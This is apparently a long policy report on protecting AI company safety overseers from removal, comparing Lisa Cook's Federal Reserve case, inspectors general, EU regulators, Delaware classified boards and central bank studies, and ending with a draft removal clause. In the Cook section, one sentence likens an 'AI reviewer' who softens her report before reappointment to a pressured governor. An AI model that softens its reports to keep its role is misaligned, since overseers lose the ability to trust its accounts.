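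The statute makes a governor removable "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, and that no court could review the president's judgment. Cook argued that cause was limited to poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post, so nothing she had done privately before her appointment could count.

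The Court rejected both definitions but did not write a complete one. It set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges must ask whether the accusation shows that she is unfit for the post or whether the president merely wants someone "more congenial". Roberts explained that a governor who could lose her job over any past misstep would keep that in mind when voting. An AI reviewer who softens her report before a decision on her reappointment is responding to the same kind of pressure.

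Trump lost because he never gave Cook a proper chance to answer. Roberts did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove her. Since at least 1901, the Court had read a fixed term with removal only for cause to include a right to notice and a hearing. The hearing can be entirely in writing, but Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The Court rejected the government's claim that a social media post demanding her resignation was sufficient notice.

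A fixed term alone would not have given her these rights. The Court explained that, without a limit on removal, the end date of a term caps how long an official may serve but does not guarantee that the official can stay until then. The same reasoning suggests that if an AI company appoints a reviewer "for three years" but says nothing about early removal, it may have promised the reviewer very little.

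The ruling helped Cook most by letting her stay in office while she sued. Other dismissed officials have had mixed results. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, also kept her post during her case, but the Court let Trump remove Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board while hers continued. It thought an official who wrongly kept using executive power would harm the government more than being unable to work would harm Wilcox.

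The decision left Trump free to try again, and on October 7, 2026, he announced a "committee of inquiry", which will recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. The committee scheduled a closed hearing for December 14, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Its three members are all senior officials in Trump's administration. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on November 6 both sides asked a judge to pause her lawsuit.

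Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that one member of the committee, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already made up his mind. According to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, Lowell also complained that Cook would have to hand over her documents immediately but would not see the White House's until a week before the hearing. He had asked what standard of cause the committee would apply and got no answer that satisfied him. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported on November 17 that she would not appear. The White House had warned her that the committee could hold her absence against her.

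Cook was thus still in office almost 15 months after President Trump first tried to fire her. A right to a hearing gives limited protection when the accuser chooses the panel. But if Trump dismisses her, Cook can return to court, where judges can examine his reasons. An AI company that let its chief executive appoint the panel would need a similar second review, such as one by an arbitrator the chief executive did not choose.

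### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit federal agencies and investigate misconduct from inside them, which makes them the closest public counterpart to an AI company's internal reviewers. The president may remove one for any reason, but he must notify Congress in writing 30 days beforehand. Since 2022, the notice has also had to include detailed reasons specific to the case. The notice gives Congress time to object and makes it harder to dismiss an inspector general quietly during an investigation.

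On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump removed about 17 inspectors general by email. The emails cited "changing priorities", and the removals took effect immediately. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, because he could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

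Neither Cook nor the inspectors general got the notice the law required, but only Cook kept her job, probably because Trump would still have to show cause if he tried again with proper notice. A fair hearing could therefore save her, whereas an inspector general would have no defense once the president had given notice and reasons in writing. In an AI company, a duty to give notice and reasons is therefore a weak substitute for a for-cause rule, unless the company also agrees that a removal without notice has no effect.

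Even the notice rule may now be in doubt. In Slaughter's case, the Court treated the removal power as something Congress cannot reduce, and a president could argue that a 30-day wait reduces it.

### Advisory boards without tenure

Members of many government advisory boards have no protection from removal. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. Its 22 founding members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights advocates and public officials. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out what AI developers, infrastructure operators and others should do to use AI safely.

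The board lasted less than nine months. On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the department's acting secretary ended the memberships of everyone on its advisory committees, citing a misuse of resources. He did not have to accuse any member of wrongdoing. The same order removed the outside members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

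Closing the AI board probably hurt safety less than closing an independent body would have. The board had no power over any company, and several of its members ran companies whose products it discussed. A new administration can also reasonably want different advisers. But a board that outsiders expect to warn the public about AI risks needs to survive a change of leadership, and officials could close this one without asking anyone.

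### European authorities

European law protects some regulators more firmly. Under the GDPR, a country must appoint the members of its data protection authority for at least four years and may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor is safer still, because only the CJEU can dismiss him.

These rules protect the officials who supervise companies, whereas the GDPR's rule on data protection officers protects people who work for the companies. The EU has partly extended the protections for officials to AI regulators. For many high-risk uses of AI in policing, border control and the courts, the AI Act requires each country to choose as regulator a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Other national AI regulators must act independently, but the Act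 does not give their members tenure.

A government can try to avoid a limit on dismissals by abolishing the post. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008 for a six-year term. On January 1, 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under its new constitution and appointed someone else to lead it. Jóri lost nearly three years of his term, although nobody had shown that he had done anything wrong.

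In April 2014 the CJEU ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12). The judges held that Hungary could reorganize its authority but had to let Jóri finish his term unless it had a legal ground for removing him. They feared that a regulator who could lose his post through a reorganization might show "prior compliance" with politicians.

Jóri did not get his post back. His successor remained in office, and his own term would have ended about five months after the judgment. The case established that a reorganization does not justify cutting a term short, but an overseer who needs to stop a dangerous AI model cannot wait more than two years for a ruling.

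The EU's scientific panel on AI has much weaker tenure. It has up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They can formally alert the office if they suspect a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone.

The Commission chooses the experts for renewable two-year terms, and the AI Act itself does not limit the grounds for dismissing them. A member who issued alerts that the Commission found inconvenient might not have her term renewed. This is less worrying than in a company, since the Commission does not profit from releasing a model. But it may have political reasons to avoid a dispute with a large developer.

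### Public and company rules compared

| | Federal Reserve governor | Member of an EU data protection authority | Director on a Delaware classified board | Member of a company's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Federal statute | The GDPR and national law | State statute, with the charter or bylaws | The charter, bylaws or a board resolution, if any |
| Who removes | The president | Whoever national law names | Stockholders | The board of directors |
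| What counts as cause | Undefined, but it must show unfitness for the post | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Undefined, but more than disagreement with management | None needed by default |
| Who reviews the decision | Federal courts | National courts and, in some cases, the CJEU | Delaware courts | Delaware courts, if the board broke a rule or its duties |
| Does she get the post back? | Yes, if she wins, and a court can keep her in it meanwhile | Depends on national law | Yes, if the removal was invalid | Only if the removal was invalid |
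| Who can change the rule | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The EU's lawmakers | The board and stockholders, for a charter rule | Whoever can amend the document, often the board alone |

A director on a classified board has protection similar to that of a Federal Reserve governor. Neither statute defines cause, both the director and the governor are entitled to charges and a chance to answer them, and a court can undo an improper removal. In the Loew's case of 1957, the Delaware court distinguished conduct that makes a director unfit to serve from a mere failure to get along with the film company's president. Roberts drew much the same distinction in Cook's case.

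The people closest to AI safety decisions are much less secure than either of them. A safety committee member has only the protection that the company chooses to put in writing. An employee reviewer whose contract allows firing only for good cause usually gets money if the company breaks it, as Humphrey's estate did, but she doesn't get her job back and so can't take part in discussing the next model.

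Public rules also tend to be easier for outsiders to enforce. The Commission could sue Hungary on its own initiative, and the law entitled members of Congress to know the reasons for removing an inspector general. Few people outside a company have comparable rights, and even the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI do not limit the removal of committee members.

### Why the American limits do not bind companies

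The president has a constitutional claim to control officials who carry out federal law, but the chief executive of an AI company has no such claim over those who check him. His powers come from the board, the charter and the bylaws, and those who grant them can withhold some. The Supreme Court did not discuss company boards in Slaughter's case, but its reasoning gives courts no ground for striking down those boards' tenure rules. The Court noted that organizations such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University do not exercise executive power merely because Congress chartered them.

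Calling a body private does not exempt it from the tenure rules for public bodies if it does the government's work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, as a nonprofit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause too. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down this double protection. If Congress gave an outside AI oversight board the power to punish developers, its members would probably lose their protection from removal too, even if the board had begun as a private body.

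Unlike federal regulators, state regulators do not act for the president. California could probably give members of a state AI commission fixed terms and allow their removal only for cause, as long as the state constitution permitted it.

The Court's argument does not bind companies, but it could still influence how they design their boards. An AI executive might say that he too must answer for the result, and cannot do so if he has to work with reviewers he no longer trusts. Caputo, who in 2024 proposed independent agencies as a model for AI companies, anticipated this objection. He accepted that protected safety teams would slow decisions, and that courts had been turning against independent agencies partly for that reason.

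Caputo argued that company and government leaders are supposed to pursue different goals. A president is meant to serve the public, so the debate over independent agencies is about how best to do that. In an AI company, the public's interest can conflict with profit, and the chief executive ultimately answers to stockholders, who may gain from a release even if it puts other people at risk. This makes the case for removal protection stronger in a company than in a government whose voters can replace the president.

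### Who can undo a company's protection

To repeal the Federal Reserve's tenure protection, a president needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. A company can move faster, because its board and a founder with most of the votes can together repeal even a charter rule within weeks.

A company may not need to repeal its tenure rule to remove its safety overseers. It can do what Hungary did and replace its safety committee with a new body that has a different name and different members. Hungary lost in court because EU law ranks above its constitution and a court outside the country could enforce it. No comparable law overrides an AI company's charter to guarantee its safety overseers a full term.

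A company can partly make up for this by letting someone else veto changes, as the members of Meta's Oversight Board can with the board's charter. At Anthropic, a charter clause could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before the company abolished its safety and risk committee or changed the committee members' terms. The founders then could not repeal the clause with only the board's approval and their own votes, although a large enough majority of stockholders might still be able to change the trust itself.

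## Does protection from removal make overseers more independent, and what does it cost?

Removal protection probably makes overseers somewhat more independent, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on AI safety boards. Few such boards exist, and companies rarely publish the boards' votes or disputes. The closest evidence, from central banks, bank risk officers and classified boards, suggests that replacing an overseer can change decisions, but that her powers, her standing and who chose her may matter more than a rule against removal. The drawbacks of such a rule depend largely on who could otherwise remove her.

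### Central bank governors

Governments often want lower interest rates than their central banks do. Lower rates help the economy for a while but tend to raise inflation, so economists use inflation as a rough test of whether a central bank resists political pressure.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It scores central bank laws on 16 features, including the governor's term and who could dismiss him, and counts how often governors changed. The law was a poor guide to how long governors stayed, since the length of the legal term, together with the decade, explained only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover. Argentine law set a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and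 they lasted about a year on average.

In developing countries, frequent changes of central bank governor were associated with higher inflation. The study's estimates imply that a country with 10 percent inflation that replaced its governor every four years would have had about 19 percent inflation if it had done so every two years. This doesn't prove that governors' lack of job security caused the inflation, because high inflation also seems to have made governors more likely to lose their jobs.

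Industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence tended to have lower inflation. Limits on lending to the government seem to account for this result, while the rules on appointing and dismissing governors added nothing significant. Governors in these countries already served five years or more on average, so the dismissal rules may have made little difference. Still, the finding suggests that an AI company should first require its safety committee's approval for every release, and then address the members' tenure.

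Long service doesn't prove independence either. Iceland changed its central bank governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of the industrial countries. Cukierman and colleagues suspect that some governors last because they do what the government wants. Japan's central bank had one of the weakest legal positions, but inflation there averaged only 3 percent in the 1980s because the finance ministry, which influenced the bank, strongly opposed inflation. An AI company whose cautious chief executive can dismiss every reviewer may likewise have a good safety record. The reviewers' lack of protection would show only when the chief executive left or became less cautious.

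### What happens after a political replacement

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, come closer to measuring the effect of removal itself. They examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks from 2000 to 2024. Using press reports, they classified 50 as political because politics seemed to explain the old governor's exit or the choice of the new one. The governors who left in these cases had served an average of 3.4 years, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

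After the announcement of a political change of central bank governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and economic growth picked up, broadly even when the new governor held conventional views. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor's views were unconventional, by one percentage point more over two years than in a comparison group. Political interference therefore seems to loosen policy whoever takes over, but to reduce confidence in the bank only when the successor is unconventional.

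The study can't fully separate these two effects. Some of the 50 governors had reached the end of their terms before a political appointee replaced them. The study also classified governors as unorthodox based on their whole time in office, so the policies that alarmed forecasters may have influenced the label.

Political changes of central bank governor were no rarer in countries with stronger central bank laws. The index used to measure those laws covers much more than dismissal, so this doesn't directly test a rule that governors can be removed only for cause. Leaders can also sometimes change the rule itself. In 2018 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, abolished the governor's five-year term by decree, according to the economics website EconoFact.

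Protecting a central bank governor from removal can also make politicians more careful about whom they choose. Bolhuis and colleagues cite research by Ioannidou and others (2022), who found that reforms giving central banks more independence were associated with more political appointments. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, published by SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, calls this a "seesaw effect". Similarly, if an AI company's management can't dismiss a safety committee member later, it may have more reason to pick someone who already agrees with it, unless somebody else makes the choice.

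### Risk officers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They gave a bank a higher score if it had a chief risk officer, if she was among its five best-paid executives and if her pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also reflected the banking experience of the risk committee's directors and how often the committee met.

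Banks with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's score was associated with a 0.62-standard-deviation fall in its tail risk, which measures how much its shares lost on the stock market's worst days. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, also found that banks with higher scores had a higher return on assets.

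A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer more. To account for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture. A new chief executive could still have changed both the bank's risk-taking and the risk officer's pay. A further test using each bank's earlier history gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but still possible.

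The score does not measure protection from removal, and an American bank can normally dismiss its risk officer at will. So an overseer without tenure can apparently restrain a company if she has enough standing and reports to directors who understand the subject. High pay may both help and hinder her, since it shows her importance but gives her more to lose. Tenure without standing could achieve much less. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, raises the possibility that banks treat a legal duty to have a risk officer and committee as "nothing more than a nuisance".

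### Classified boards and company value

Classified boards make directors harder to remove. Economists disagree about how this affects a company's value, which they usually measure by comparing the market value of its assets with their book value. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) and *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) take opposing sides. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) argues that neither side is right. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) has since examined nearly all listed American companies.

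| Study | Years | Effect of a classified board on value |
|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and Cohen | 1995–2002 | Negative |
| Cremers and colleagues | 1978–2015 | Positive for innovative companies and those that depend on close ties with customers or partners |
| Amihud and colleagues | 1991–2013 | None that is statistically significant |
| Guernsey and colleagues | 1991–2020 | Positive for newly listed companies and negative for older ones until about 2010, then no such pattern |

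The two sides made different comparisons. Bebchuk and Cohen compared companies with classified boards to companies without them. But companies with classified boards often have other takeover defenses, and once Amihud and his coauthors accounted for these, the negative effect was no longer significant. Cremers and his coauthors compared the same company before and after it adopted or dropped a classified board. This removes permanent differences between companies, but a company can change a great deal in 20 years. When Amihud and his coauthors split their data into two periods, the positive effect was no longer significant either.

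Companies also choose whether to classify their boards, and the reason for that choice, rather than the classified board itself, may affect their value. Massachusetts removed the choice in 1990 by imposing classified boards on companies incorporated there. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* found that the value of innovative companies then rose. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang studied court rulings instead in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* and found that investors reacted as if classified boards lowered a company's value. Critics found that result fragile, but Cohen and Wang (2017) defended it in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*.

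These studies measure what protection costs stockholders, not whether it makes directors independent. A director who does her job by delaying a dangerous model may lower the company's value. The evidence suggests that the cost is smaller at young companies that invest heavily in research, as AI developers do. But the benefits in these studies come partly from protection against takeovers, which Anthropic's founders can already block.

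### How far the evidence applies to model releases

Central banks are the closest comparison, because a governor and an AI overseer both face powerful people who want more permissive decisions. But outsiders can judge a governor's work from regular inflation figures, whereas if a safety committee stops a model, nobody learns what the model would have done.

An AI overseer may also need formal protection more than a central bank governor does, because investors may react differently to a dismissal. A government that dismisses a respected governor risks alarming the markets, and that risk may protect the governor better than the law does. But investors in an AI company might welcome the dismissal of a committee member who was delaying a profitable model.

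A central bank also has its own economists, whereas a safety committee usually depends on the company's employees for its evidence. That makes it more like a bank's risk committee, and the results for banks suggest choosing members with expertise and having them meet regularly, as well as giving them tenure. Replacing one member also matters more on a small committee. On a committee of seven, it changes the outcome only when the vote is close, but Anthropic's safety and risk committee has just two members.

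### When the wrong people keep their seats

Protection from removal can also keep bad overseers in their posts. Suppose an AI company gives a safety committee member a five-year term and allows her removal only for cause. After two years she no longer keeps up with how researchers test new models, but she attends every meeting, reads the summaries and votes to approve. The company would struggle to show that this is neglect of duty, so she could stay for another three years. A colleague who votes against every release regardless of the evidence would be just as hard to remove.

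A for-cause rule still lets a company remove someone who can't do the job. The governor of the Bank of Finland was dismissed in 1983 because of chronic alcoholism, as EconoFact notes. A member with poor judgment is harder to remove, and the company may have to wait for that member's term to end.

That wait does little harm if the alternative is to let management remove her. Executives have no strong reason to dismiss a member who is idle or has come to share their views, because she causes them no trouble. They are more likely to act against a member who votes no. The wait does more harm if an independent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could otherwise remove her.

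### Slower decisions and withheld information

Caputo concedes that protected safety teams slow decisions and use money and effort that could otherwise go toward delivering the benefits of AI, but he says "these are the costs of regulation". AI companies have asked governments to let them regulate themselves, and he argues that they must first show that their internal institutions can protect the public even when that means giving up large profits.

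Removal protection also causes less delay than this objection implies. A committee that can refuse a release can delay it whether or not its members are protected. Protection adds delay only when management would otherwise have ended the dispute by replacing a member, which is what the protection is meant to prevent. If a committee is slow, the company can give it a deadline without controlling who sits on it.

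Withheld information is a more serious problem. An executive who can't dismiss a critic can stop telling her things. He might send her a two-page summary instead of the test results, or ask for her approval the day before a launch. A protected member can refuse to approve the model until she sees the results, without risking her seat. But this works only if the company needs her approval and she knows that something is missing.

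Governments can also put pressure on officials without dismissing them. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 in *Populism and central bank independence*. When populist rhetoric increased in a country, its central bank laws tended to become weaker, but governors were no more likely to lose their posts early. The researchers point out that dismissals are visible and politically damaging, so governments may prefer criticism, threats and changes to the law. If these work, they don't need to replace the governor. An AI company that makes dismissal harder should therefore expect more pressure of other kinds, such as cuts to a committee's staff or mandate.

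### Weaker accountability to owners

Stockholders have a legitimate interest in being able to replace people who run their company badly. NBER's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) reports Bebchuk and Cohen's finding that companies with classified boards did not show the same loss of value when the rule was in the bylaws, which stockholders could change, as when it was in the charter. About 10 percent of the companies with classified boards had the rule in their bylaws. Investors may have accepted long terms as long as they could still intervene.

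An AI company can't easily copy this compromise. If stockholders can repeal the protection, a founder with most of the votes can repeal it whenever a safety committee blocks a model the founder wants to release. If they can't, stockholders may be stuck for years with a committee that makes bad decisions.

The main reply is Caputo's argument that the public's interest can conflict with profit. This argument applies to safety decisions but not to the rest of the business, so a company can limit the cost by protecting the people who decide on safety and leaving the other directors easy to replace.

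Protected members would still need to answer to someone. Scheurer and her coauthors argue that independence and accountability can support each other when a central bank has clear objectives and explains its decisions. A safety committee could publish its reasons for approving or delaying a model, leaving out details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then judge whether the committee was too strict or too lenient, which they can't do at OpenAI.

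### Can removal protection withstand the profit motive?

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, doubts that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic can restrain the profit motive. In Caputo's summary, Tallarita holds that an internal safety team won't survive unless someone with power built into the company's basic structure can stand up to the chief executive. Caputo thinks the 2023 dispute at OpenAI supports this view, and reports that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024. In Frazier's podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), released two weeks after Anthropic published its prospectus, Tallarita discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

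The history of central banks partly supports his doubt. In Argentina, the governor's legal term gave little protection in practice. But Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because a statute required cause for removal and the courts enforced it. Most AI overseers lack an outside authority, like those courts, that can keep them in office while a dispute over their removal continues.

Caputo would combine a board or trust that can overrule the chief executive with protection for the safety teams below it, and have those teams report to it directly. He still thinks government regulation would be necessary, and that democratic oversight serves the public better than any internal company safeguard. If Tallarita is right, a chief executive who controls the board can end reviewers' tenure whenever he decides to change the rule.

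## What would a removal clause for an AI safety board have to contain?

A removal clause has to list the grounds for removing a member, rule out removal over a safety judgment, and give the decision to someone other than management. It also has to fix the number of seats, the members' terms and pay, and the votes needed to change the clause, because an executive who can't remove a member will look for another way to get the same result. A well-drafted clause blocks most of these workarounds, but it can't make executives candid or stop them from pressing a member to resign.

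### Eight ways around a removal rule

| Way around the rule | Provision that answers it | Where it has to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a member's term end | One long term without reappointment | Charter, trust agreement or the member's contract |
| Adding friendlier members | A fixed number of seats | Charter, or an outside board's own charter |
| Abolishing the safety board or merging it into another body | A guarantee of its existence and powers | Charter, or a contract with an outside board |
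| Cutting its budget | Several years' money, paid in advance | An irrevocable trust |
| Withholding information | No launch without the board's approval, and a right to see records | Charter or contract |
| Narrowing its remit | A remit defined by what a model can do, whatever the product is called | Charter or contract |
| Amending the rule | A large majority, plus the consent of someone outside management | The same document as the rule |
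| Pressing a member to resign | No resignations signed in advance, and a successor whom management doesn't choose | Charter or contract |

Some of these things have already happened. OpenAI's board rebuilt its safety committee within months, and Meta cut its Oversight Board's budget. Adding members is often the easiest of them. For example, according to Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), the company's charter and bylaws let its board of directors set its own size by resolution.

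No clause can fully prevent a company from withholding information. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine company records for a purpose related to her position, and a company that refuses has to prove that her purpose is improper. Outside members and employees need a contract for a similar right. But the right covers only existing records, so it doesn't help a member if nobody ran the test she needed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members cultivate a few trusted employees. A clause can't create that trust, but it can forbid the company from punishing employees who talk to members.

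A removal clause cannot prevent a member from resigning under pressure. A Delaware director may resign at any time, and executives can make her work unpleasant without breaking any rule. At most, the clause can make her resignation less useful to the executives by letting the remaining members choose her successor.

Delaware's default rules for committees give an executive another way to get around the clause. On a committee of five directors, three are enough for a meeting, and two of those three can decide. The Delaware Code also lets the full board name alternates to replace an absent or "disqualified" member. An executive could schedule a vote for a day when two cautious members are away, or have the board declare that one of them has a conflict of interest and replace that member with an alternate. The clause should require three votes out of five, however many members attend, and let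 the committee choose its own alternates.

### Grounds and excluded grounds

The list of grounds for removal should be short and specific. It could include serious misconduct in office, a deliberate breach of security, a hidden conflict of interest, repeated failure to attend, and an illness that keeps a member from working for many months. It should not include "loss of confidence" or "failure to cooperate with management", because either could be applied to a member who votes no.

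The clause should also state that a safety judgment made in good faith is never a ground for removal. This should cover the member's votes, the tests and records she asked for, and the experts she consulted. The EU's rule on auditors similarly bars dismissal over disagreements about accounting.

Facebook, now Meta, accepted such a rule in 2019, when it settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors. According to a statement by the majority of FTC commissioners (2019), a revised charter would prevent Mark Zuckerberg, the company's controlling stockholder, from removing members over their good-faith work on the committee.

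Accounts of the vote required for removal differ. The FTC's press release refers to a supermajority of the board, while its fact sheet applies the supermajority only to removal without cause. The legal news site JD Supra reports that removal takes both cause and two-thirds of the outstanding shares. A shareholder vote is more plausible than a board vote, because Delaware directors can't vote a colleague off the board. A two-thirds shareholder vote would also have kept Zuckerberg from removing a member alone, since he held a majority of the votes but less than two-thirds.

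An executive could abuse the words "good faith" by claiming that a member who objects to every model isn't judging any of them honestly. The clause should require the executive to prove this claim. Dropping the words would prevent the abuse but would also protect a member who blocked a launch to help a competitor.

The charter can't make the grounds for removing a director too narrow. Section 141(k) lets stockholders remove a director for cause, and a court would probably reject a definition of cause that left out dishonesty, for example. The clause can be stricter about committee seats, for which the statute sets no grounds.

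### Who decides, and by what procedure

Someone other than the executive seeking a member's removal should decide whether there are grounds for it. The Delaware Code allows a charter provision to depend on a "determination or action by any person or body", as long as the charter clearly explains how. A charter could therefore let the board of directors remove a safety committee member only after an independent arbitrator finds that one of the listed grounds applies. A court might still object to this arrangement under section 141(c).

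A weaker version requires a second committee to agree to the removal. Under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter*, members serve at the discretion of the board of directors, but the board can remove a member only if its nominating committee recommends it. This protects members only while the nominating committee is independent of the chief executive. The same rule would do little at Anthropic if the founders control the company's nominating committee, as La Nación expects.

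Before the arbitrator decides, the member should receive written charges and the evidence for them, have perhaps 30 days to reply, and get a hearing. She should keep her vote and her access to the company's models in the meantime. Otherwise an accusation alone would exclude her during the weeks when her vote matters. If the company suspects her of leaking secrets, it could suspend her access to the most sensitive files for a few days while the arbitrator considers whether to extend the suspension.

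The company should publish the charges, the member's reply and the decision within days, leaving out details that would help attackers. It should also publish any statement a resigning member wants to make. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose. The corporation's charter can require it to report more often and to make the reports public. Those reports could list every departure from the safety board, which would make a pattern of short stays easier to notice.

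### Terms, pay and vacancies

A company can limit each member to a single long term, so that she isn't under pressure to win reappointment, and stagger the terms. If a safety board has five members with five-year terms and one seat opens each year, replacing a majority of three through ordinary turnover takes between two and three years. A member may still hope for a job at the company afterward, so the clause should bar her from working there for a year or two after her term ends.

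An outside board can adopt these terms freely, but a Delaware company's own directors can have terms longer than three years only if they are elected by a class of stock. The charter should also state that a director on the safety committee keeps that seat until her term as a director ends.

By default, a company's board of directors sets the pay of its own members, including those on the safety committee. The clause should fix the safety members' pay for the whole term, in cash, because company stock could lose value whenever they delay a launch. The safety board also needs a budget for its own staff and tests. Caputo suggests a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth, so that reviewers can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

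Thompson Hine notes that when stockholders remove a director, the remaining directors can normally fill the vacancy. If most of them are management's allies, they can choose the successor. On a safety board, the remaining members should choose the successor, perhaps with the approval of an independent trust.

The voting rule matters while a seat is empty. Suppose three of five members oppose a launch and management removes one of them. If the company may launch unless a majority objects, the two-to-two tie lets the launch go ahead. If it may launch only with three votes in favor, the tie blocks the launch, and management gains nothing until it gets a friendlier successor. The second rule is safer, but Schuett and colleagues point out that requiring too large a majority can leave a board unable to decide anything. Three votes out of five seems a reasonable compromise.

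### Which document makes the clause binding

For a committee of directors, the clause belongs in the charter, because directors can often amend the bylaws alone. The clause must still be lawful. A Delaware court struck down the for-cause rule of VAALCO, an oil company, even though the rule was in both its charter and its bylaws, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016).

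Companies can make their charters harder to amend. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, if a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only the same larger vote can repeal that requirement. For example, if removing a safety committee member takes seven of nine directors, deleting that rule also takes seven. The section also covers nonprofits, so the OpenAI Foundation could protect its safety committee this way.

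If a removal clause can be amended only by a large majority, it should require the same majority for any merger or conversion that would weaken it. Otherwise, the company may be able to avoid the requirement. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation with a new charter that was inconsistent with some of those articles. The chief executive held about 49 percent of the votes, almost a simple majority. A stockholder sued to enforce the two-thirds requirement, but Fioravanti (2024) held in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* that it did not apply, because the charter did not extend it to conversions. The stockholder also conceded that the company could have avoided the requirement through a merger.

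An outside board depends on its contract with the company as well as on its own charter. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company can usually break such a contract and pay compensation, whereas rights under company law are enforceable. This may overstate the difference. Fioravanti notes that a Delaware court can order a company to perform a contract "in an appropriate case". But a judge might hesitate to make a company share its unreleased models with people it no longer trusts, so the contract should state that both sides want a court to order performance if either breaks it.

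Trustees need their protection written into the trust agreement, and employee reviewers need it in their employment contracts. If the protection is also part of a settlement with a regulator, the regulator can enforce it from outside the company. The FTC's settlement with Facebook also protected employees by allowing only the privacy committee to remove the compliance officers who ran the company's privacy program. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask OpenAI for similar terms.

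### Who could enforce it

A director who believes her removal was invalid can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide. Under the Delaware Code, any stockholder or other director can also ask, and the court can rule on whether a resignation was valid. This procedure covers directors and officers but not committee seats, so a member who lost only her committee seat would have to sue for breach of the charter. The company could make sure she can sue by giving her a share of its stock. In the Trade Desk case, a stockholder sued on October 4, 2024, and the court had ruled against him by November 6. A ruling within about a month is fast enough to affect many launches. The clause should also require the company to pay a member's legal costs as they arise.

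Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Section 367, the plaintiffs need 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. OpenAI isn't listed, so its stockholders would need the full 2 percent.

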